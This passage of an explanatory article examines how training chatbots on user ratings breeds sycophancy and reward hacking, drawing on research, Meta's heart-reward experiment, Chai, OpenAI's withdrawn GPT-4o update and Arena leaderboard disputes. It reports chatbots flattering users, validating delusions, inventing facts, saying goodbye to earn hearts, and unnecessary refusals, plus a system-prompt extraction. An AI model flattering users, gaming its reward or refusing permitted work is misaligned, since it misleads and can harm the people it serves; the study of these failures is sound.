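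Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of the first two conditions. For the exact optimum, a behaviour becomes more common if it is positively correlated, among the reference model's own replies, with exp(r/β), where r is the reward. When β is large, this has a simple approximation. If q is the share of replies that show the behaviour and g is their average lead in reward,

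change in share ≈ q × (1 − q) × g / β

The factor q × (1 − q) is close to zero if the model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour. Feedback therefore does little to make a chatbot more sycophantic about a fact if the chatbot is confident of it regardless of what the user believes. But a company that trains each release from the previous one can raise q step by step. With the weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, three releases would raise the rate of flattery from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%.

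When β is small, a lead in average score can wrongly predict which replies become more common, because the average of exp(r/β) depends mostly on the highest scores. Suppose every candid reply scores 1, while 90% of agreeable replies score 0 and 10% score 2, for an average of 0.2. With β at 1, training reduces the share of agreeable replies from 10% to about 6%. With β at 0.1, the agreeable replies that score 2 raise that share above 99%.

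A second reward can counteract the effect of user ratings. For example, if an accuracy reward with a weight of 0.7 scores the candid reply 0.2 higher, it subtracts 0.14 from w × b in the formula. With a weight of 0.1 on user ratings, flattery then falls from 10% to about 7%. With a weight of 0.3, it still rises to about 35%. Tripling the weight on user ratings can therefore turn a decrease in flattery into an increase, even if the accuracy reward stays the same.

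Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models for this kind of bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. The scored replies came from a model instructed to agree or disagree, so they may differ from what a chatbot would write without those instructions.

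Training against a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes a fault does not necessarily make the fault more common. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots against two reward models whose scores did not distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones. One, built on Qwen, scored invented details above honest uncertainty. After training against it, a Qwen chatbot made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% of tests, up from 83%. The other reward model, built on Llama, did not score invention higher. After training against it instead, the same chatbot made up facts in only 17% of tests, but it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%. Neither reward model much rewarded or penalized adopting a user's wrong suggestion, and the chatbots' tendency to do so hardly changed.

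Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so their opposite biases probably came from the language models they were built on. A chatbot can therefore acquire a habit that its raters never rewarded.

### Training too hard against the score

Reward hacking means raising the reward score through features that go with high ratings, without giving better replies. It becomes more likely as training optimises harder against an imperfect reward model, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. They usually measure it by using the score from a stronger reward model, the gold reward, as a stand-in for true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), as summarised by Aouad and colleagues, found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the model's KL divergence from its starting point, then beyond some point stalls or falls.

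Aouad and colleagues added the amount of data to this picture. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The result also suggests that a developer should let the model's drift grow only in proportion to log M. In experiments where Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted replies by their scores, the predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation. They have not yet tested this prediction with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

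The noise in this law is random, so the law doesn't cover the one-sided raters. A reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still reward flattery. More comparisons would improve its predictions of those choices without correcting the bias.

Over-optimisation does not always end in collapse. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained their chatbots for 600 steps with a KL penalty, the gold reward levelled off while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the increase in the reward model's score had no matching improvement in gold reward.

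Short trials can miss later changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared six altered reward models by how far the score exceeded the gold reward. The ranking after about 25 steps had largely reversed by step 200, although three realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their order.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the benefit shrinks with each round. A deployed chatbot constantly receives fresh ratings. A developer can use them to discover that users dislike a trick the reward model had overrated, but they don't help if users like the trick.

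### One rating among a million

Suppose the one-sided raters and everybody else provide a million ratings of the same two kinds of reply, and one person changes their choice. The candid reply's share rises from 44% to 44.0001%, and its score changes by about four millionths. With β at 0.1 and user ratings as the only reward, this changes about one reply in 100,000. If user ratings have a weight of 0.1 beside other rewards, it changes about one in two million. With a million ratings, the standard error of the share is 0.05 percentage points, 500 times the effect of that one choice.

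A single rating can matter more on subjects with few other ratings. If only ten people have rated replies about a rare disease, one careless click is a tenth of the ratings on that subject. The reward model's scores for such replies also depend partly on ratings of other medical questions, which can dilute the mistake or add another bias. People who want to shift a model with false ratings can increase their effect by coordinating.

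### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

So far the 55% who prefer candour have counted as right and the one-sided raters as wrong, but a developer who sees only the votes can't make this distinction. If the candid reply gets 44% of the votes, a fifth of raters may be clicking on praise by reflex, or 56% of users may prefer encouragement after thinking about it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, purpose or mood. They prove that a reward model trained on enough comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against all the others. The proof assumes that the data covers every pair equally often and that the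 reward model can give each reply any score.

The Borda count can rank a reply below one that most users like less. Suppose the example also included a third reply, a badly written version of the agreeable one. 55% of users like the candid reply best, then the agreeable one, then the badly written one. The other 45% like the agreeable reply best and the candid one least. The candid reply then wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. The agreeable reply wins 45% of its comparisons with the candid one and all of its comparisons with the badly written one, an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores the agreeable reply highest, although nobody misclicked and most users prefer the candid one. The result depends on which replies the developer chose to compare.

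Votes also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover each reply's average benefit from comparisons between replies alone, even with unlimited data.

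If hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to the value of every reply, the learned ranking generally still matches the ranking by average benefit. Many ordinary lapses of judgement meet this condition, but it doesn't hold when people compare a reply that some love and others hate with one that everybody finds acceptable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a real dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both.

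The team also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that raters disagreed for reasons missing from the data. Judging replies by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the best case, but helpfulness accuracy was about two points lower than the standard model's. A company could use the same approach to find replies that divide its users, though it would still have to decide whose preference to follow.

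### When the prompt reveals who is rating

A reward model doesn't have to average two groups' preferences if the prompt or the earlier conversation distinguishes them. Suppose the raters who always choose the agreeable reply also tend to write that they have put their heart into the plan. The reward model can learn to score praise higher than candour only after such messages. The chatbot then flatters one user in five and stays candid with the rest, so even a small group of raters can change how it treats people who write like them.

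A reward model can learn preferences that vary with the prompt. This can be useful, as when experts prefer short answers and beginners prefer long ones, but it also means that opposing biases don't always cancel. Shapira and colleagues point out that a preference for agreement doesn't favour either side of a debate. If supporters of a policy reward replies that support it and opponents reward replies that oppose it, a dataset with equal numbers of each looks balanced, but the reward model can still learn to reward agreement with whatever view the prompt expresses.

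Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. They conjecture that using other people as raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

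## What happened when companies trained chatbots on their users' ratings?

Meta, OpenAI and the companion app Chai have each tuned a chatbot on feedback from its users and then measured how users responded. Meta published the most complete account, which runs from the choice of signal to a test on live users. OpenAI's account is shorter and covers an update it had to withdraw. In all three cases, users judged replies to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse.

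### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. Before training on these reactions, Han and colleagues compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week, controlling for differences such as the number of prompts sent on the first day. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts were also easy to interpret and, though rare, numerous enough to train on.

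The link between leaving hearts and coming back is only a correlation. Someone who enjoys chatting with an AI may do both whatever the replies are like.

Training the policy requires a reward model that can rank several replies to the same prompt, so the team also checked whether a model trained on separate yes/no ratings could do this. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired comparisons, kept one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model to classify that reply as preferred or not. On new pairs, this model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full comparisons.

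The reward model for hearts scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time, and its scores were only weakly related to reply length. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

### More hearts and less help

Meta trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). It then randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

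| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These increases are small in absolute terms because users rarely leave hearts. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative increases are 0.7% to 18.7% at the lower weight and 18.7% to 37.4% at the higher one. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one user can leave many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater, and the increase at the lower weight could be due to chance.

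An extra 280 hearts per million replies would also do little for retention. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the correlation Meta measured implies that a new user's odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals to explore next.

The reported loss of helpfulness was 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Percentages are a poor measure of this loss because scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% drop into a 2% drop without changing the chatbots. The gaps between scores are more informative. If each gap were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness reward model would predict that an annotator prefers the original chatbot's reply to the lower-weight version's about 52% of the time, and to the higher-weight version's about 56% of the time.

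Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed the same. Han and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move, so any movement towards getting more hearts leaves less for the other goals.

Unsafe replies also became slightly more common, probably because the heart reward penalised some valid refusals. The team tried using a safety classifier to remove the examples responsible, but this barely helped. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias, which apparently only partly worked.

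The chatbots trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they had also been most common in the training data.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give a heart as they leave. In Meta's training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one as the average reply. These users were presumably pleased with the conversation that was ending, but the reward model learned only that replies with farewells tend to get hearts. The chatbots that produced the data probably rarely said goodbye to someone who had just said hello, so the reward model had little evidence that people would dislike such replies.

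The chatbot learned to say goodbye at the wrong time, which is an example of reward hacking. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the chatbot and it answers that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the chatbot says goodbye after every message.

When the team read conversations, it saw such repetition only at the higher weight, but word counts show that the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower one. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Reading samples can miss such a shift because a habit that appears in one reply in fifty looks normal in any single conversation.

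The farewells explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. The warmer tone probably accounts for much of the rest.

Han and colleagues suggest crediting a reply for hearts only when its helpfulness score is also high. A reply would then get credit for a farewell when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello. They left this for future work, but found that trying several weights and comparing the results was a practical way to limit the problem.

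### Could Meta predict the hearts in advance?

The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts came from ten earlier chatbot versions, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts. The relationship is strong, but its exact strength is uncertain with so few versions (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99).

The predictions were also roughly right for the two versions that Meta did train for hearts. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, compared with actual increases of 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, though within the margin of error, and they ranked the versions correctly.

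Han and colleagues acknowledge that predicted hearts, even when accurate, are a poor release test on their own. The version that was least helpful and said goodbye most often would have scored highest.

### Chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Chai had tried a simpler method two years earlier. Its app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that used an open model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to send. The open model was not trained further on users' reactions.

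The reward model learned from what users did. One version predicted whether they would keep writing, another whether they would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
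|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

On Chai, an app people use for entertainment, selecting replies that kept users writing produced the longest conversations, but selecting replies that users accepted brought more people back a month later. Combining the two signals gave the best retention, although conversations were shorter than when Chai selected only for replies that kept users writing.

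In separate tests, each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a smaller competitor can't easily match with a better reward model.

Deliberate ratings were less useful to Chai. It asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. A model that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than pursuing the best ones.

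Chai optimised for engagement and did not test whether the longer conversations were good for users. Engagement also depends on things other than what a chatbot writes. When Chai added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. A company that compares a slow model with a fast one can therefore mistake speed for better replies.

Meta later worked on similar characters at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it tuned the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight more versions by April 2025. It ran a seven-day A/B test of each, typically giving the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%. It measured how regularly people engaged ("breadth") and how much those people engaged ("depth"). Seven of the eight versions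 improved both, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Users' reactions played a small part in training these characters. The team built models to predict five signals: whether the user would write again within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or send written feedback. It found that these signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, and only to help select replies for fine-tuning. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. A company can therefore optimise for engagement with very few user ratings by paying other people to judge what users will find engaging.

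The one unsuccessful version had an unusually high win rate before its A/B test. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than those of the previous version, when 50% to 65% was normal. A second reward model, trained on conversations with staff and contractors, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The characters had also begun to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation against the first reward model, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

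In this case, the A/B test detected the faulty version because users engaged with it less. The metrics the team lists for checking replies include emojis, preachiness, unnecessary refusals and positive sentiment, but none measures sycophancy. If a version had increased engagement by agreeing with users, that increase would have counted as an improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some users. A version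 known internally as HH performed best. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. The company acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. It later said this was the wrong decision.

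The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy at the time, so there was no sycophancy score to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

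The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By OpenAI's own account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided to restore the previous version.

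That previous version, released in late March and known as GG, had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a model that OpenAI itself considered too agreeable.

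### How much of it was due to the thumbs?

OpenAI offered two explanations for the shift within days of each other. In its first post, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, which it called an early assessment, it attributed the shift to several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

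The employees' account is more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Still, the new reward was probably not the only cause, because GG was already sycophantic without it. Older uses of thumbs ratings, which OpenAI treats as a normal part of training in its first post, may also have contributed.

Users' choices between replies may have had an even larger influence. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, December 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, describes OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT more popular. In notes under the same title, the blogger ziyunli quotes the story on a method known inside OpenAI as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". According to people involved in the training, cited in the story, ChatGPT showed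 users two competing replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. OpenAI's posts mention such choices only as a way to compare versions.

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals were hardly better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe. But GPT-4o was popular with users, and engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, according to the passages ziyunli quotes.

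The system prompt is another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed that he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions before and after the rollback (Fortune, 2025). The earlier version supposedly included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe". If the claim is right, part of the problem came from an instruction OpenAI wrote rather than from training. OpenAI did reduce the sycophancy by editing the system prompt, but this doesn't prove that the prompt caused it, because a new instruction can also suppress behavior learned in training.

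How much the thumbs data contributed is therefore unknown. To measure this, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new reward and compare the two versions, and it doesn't report doing so in either of its posts. Meta made this kind of comparison when it trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Its experiment is better evidence of what a reward based on user reactions does by itself, although a heart may encourage warmth more strongly than a thumbs-up does.

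### Why the A/B tests looked good

OpenAI's training rewarded the model for earning good thumbs ratings, and its A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings, so the tests partly measured how well the training had succeeded. If users tend to reward flattery, that bias affects both the training signal and the tests, and a sycophantic version passes because it flatters users.

An A/B test also averages over everyone in it. Suppose an update pleases most users but seriously harms one in a thousand. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 100 who are harmed, too few to make much difference to the average rating or the number of visits. Some of them might even raise the metrics by returning more often. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean 500,000 people harmed after release.

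Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases cannot establish how much sycophancy contributed, or how many of the crises a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented, but they show that a company needs to look for serious harm directly. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

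The reaction to HH also showed that test users can differ from the people who speak up after a release. A/B test users liked HH on average, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. Test users mostly rated individual replies, and a compliment may please someone the first time and annoy them by the tenth. Test users also saw only their own compliments, while people who discussed the update online could compare answers and discover that the chatbot was calling other users geniuses too.

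### What has OpenAI changed?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It had made the opposite decision about HH. The company also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, and let volunteers try some updates and comment on them before release.

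In its first post, OpenAI also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. Three months later, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company had changed how it used feedback and was getting better at measuring whether ChatGPT was useful over time. The post gives no details of the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI removed the thumbs reward, reduced its weight or corrected it in some other way.

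Tracking users over a longer period doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If the employees' account is right, users came back to HH more often as well as rating it higher, so a reward for daily visits would also have favoured it. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do, but it still tracks whether they return each day, week or month. Its reasoning is that people come back to something useful, though they may also come back for company or praise.

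OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a rise in use is weak evidence that a chatbot is helping its users.

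Outside tests suggest that later models improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to each condition, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

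These tests compared entire models, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its use of feedback. OpenAI had also worked specifically on how GPT-5 responds to people in distress. The results are good evidence that GPT-5 was safer for vulnerable users, but not that changing the use of thumbs ratings made it safer. They also provide little evidence about ordinary flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan.

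Some users disliked the change and said the new model felt cold. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

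In December, Altman declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks so that the company could focus on ChatGPT. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that his memo called for "better use of user signals". The Wall Street Journal story links that phrase to users' choices between side-by-side responses, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o.

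## How do votes on public comparison sites affect chatbots?

Public comparison sites let anyone choose between two replies, as OpenAI does privately with its own users, and publish a ranking of models based on their votes. The best-known site, Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Researchers also collected LMSYS-Chat-1M there. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Companies advertise their places in the ranking, so they have a reason to build chatbots that voters like.

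### From a vote to a score

On the comparison site described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and gets replies from two models that the site chooses, shown side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the paper treats the votes as unaffected by the models' reputations.

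The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, but with one score per chatbot instead of one per reply. This lets it rank chatbots that were never compared directly, as long as they were compared with some of the same others. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of votes that aren't ties, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Chatbot Arena* and found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

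### Two routes into a chatbot

The votes and prompts can become training data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt the site sends to that model. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also offered developers of unreleased models a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and early access to data if they wanted to improve their models. A developer can also use this data indirectly, for example to decide how much coding or maths to include in its training mix.

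The ranking can also determine which model a company releases. Companies often end up with several candidates that are good at different things. The site tests candidates under anonymous labels and gives the company the scores privately. If the company releases the highest-scoring candidate, voters influence the chatbot much as users do in the company's own A/B tests, but the voters may not resemble its customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the voters as disproportionately developers, and cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

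### What did *The Leaderboard Illusion* find?

Singh and colleagues examined two million comparisons involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025, and argued that the comparison site's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google, by collecting random comparisons from the site in early 2025. It found none from academic labs. It estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Testing more variants also brings in more data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

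This data is useful partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the benefit of such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from the site. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between that version's reply and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

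| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Fine-tuning on the site's data more than doubled the win rate on prompts like the site's and slightly lowered the MMLU score. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the votes, because the fine-tuning data contained both prompts and replies.

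### How well does LMArena's reply hold up?

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of these conclusions. It pointed out that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMArena had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. However, large companies have more variants to submit, so they still have more influence under the same policy.

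LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' estimate of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure as 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from the definition of "open". The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

LMArena also objected, fairly, that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes, so the experiment can't show a 112% gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment is stronger evidence that models learn something specific to the site from its data than it is of how many places a developer would gain.

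The most important disagreement is about private testing. Every score contains some luck, so a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will usually publish a score inflated by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

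Cohere submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly noted that the margins of error overlapped, but a developer can still benefit from chance differences like this one by discarding the lower score. New votes after release would gradually remove this advantage.

Even if LMArena is right that the published scores are nearly unbiased, private testing still selects chatbots for whatever the voters like, because fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the tests identify the best variant, it should score about 40 points above the average one and beat it in about 56% of votes. Collecting more votes would not remove that advantage. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena said that if testing helps models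 suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental did very well on LMArena. Meta had released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of that model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the ranking. The downloadable version came 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

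Meta described the submission as a chat-optimised version and said it experimented with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the name that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

The gap between the two versions suggests that a developer can rise many places in the rankings by tuning a model for conversation. Meta's tuning improved its position without improving the model that people downloaded. If a developer released its tuned version, everyone who used it would get a model fitted to the voters' tastes.

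### Length, formatting and tone

Some of what voters like has little to do with whether a reply is correct. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, developed a correction called style control, which the site introduced in August 2024. It adds the differences between two replies in length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula for the scores. With length alone, the formula is

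P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a − b + g × z]))

Here a and b are the scores of the two models, g measures how strongly voters favour length, and z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. A 40-word reply therefore counts as much longer than a 20-word one (z is 0.33), but a 520-word reply counts as only slightly longer than a 500-word one (z is 0.02). The regression estimates a, b and g together. Because each model's replies vary in length, it can compare a model's results when its reply was longer than its opponent's with its results when its reply was shorter.

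Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its replies are typically twice as long. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total of about 0.41 inside the square brackets. If g is 0.9, length accounts for 0.3 of this. The remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of the time if the replies were equally long.

Li and colleagues found that a response's length affected votes most and its formatting much less. After they corrected for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose in the rankings.

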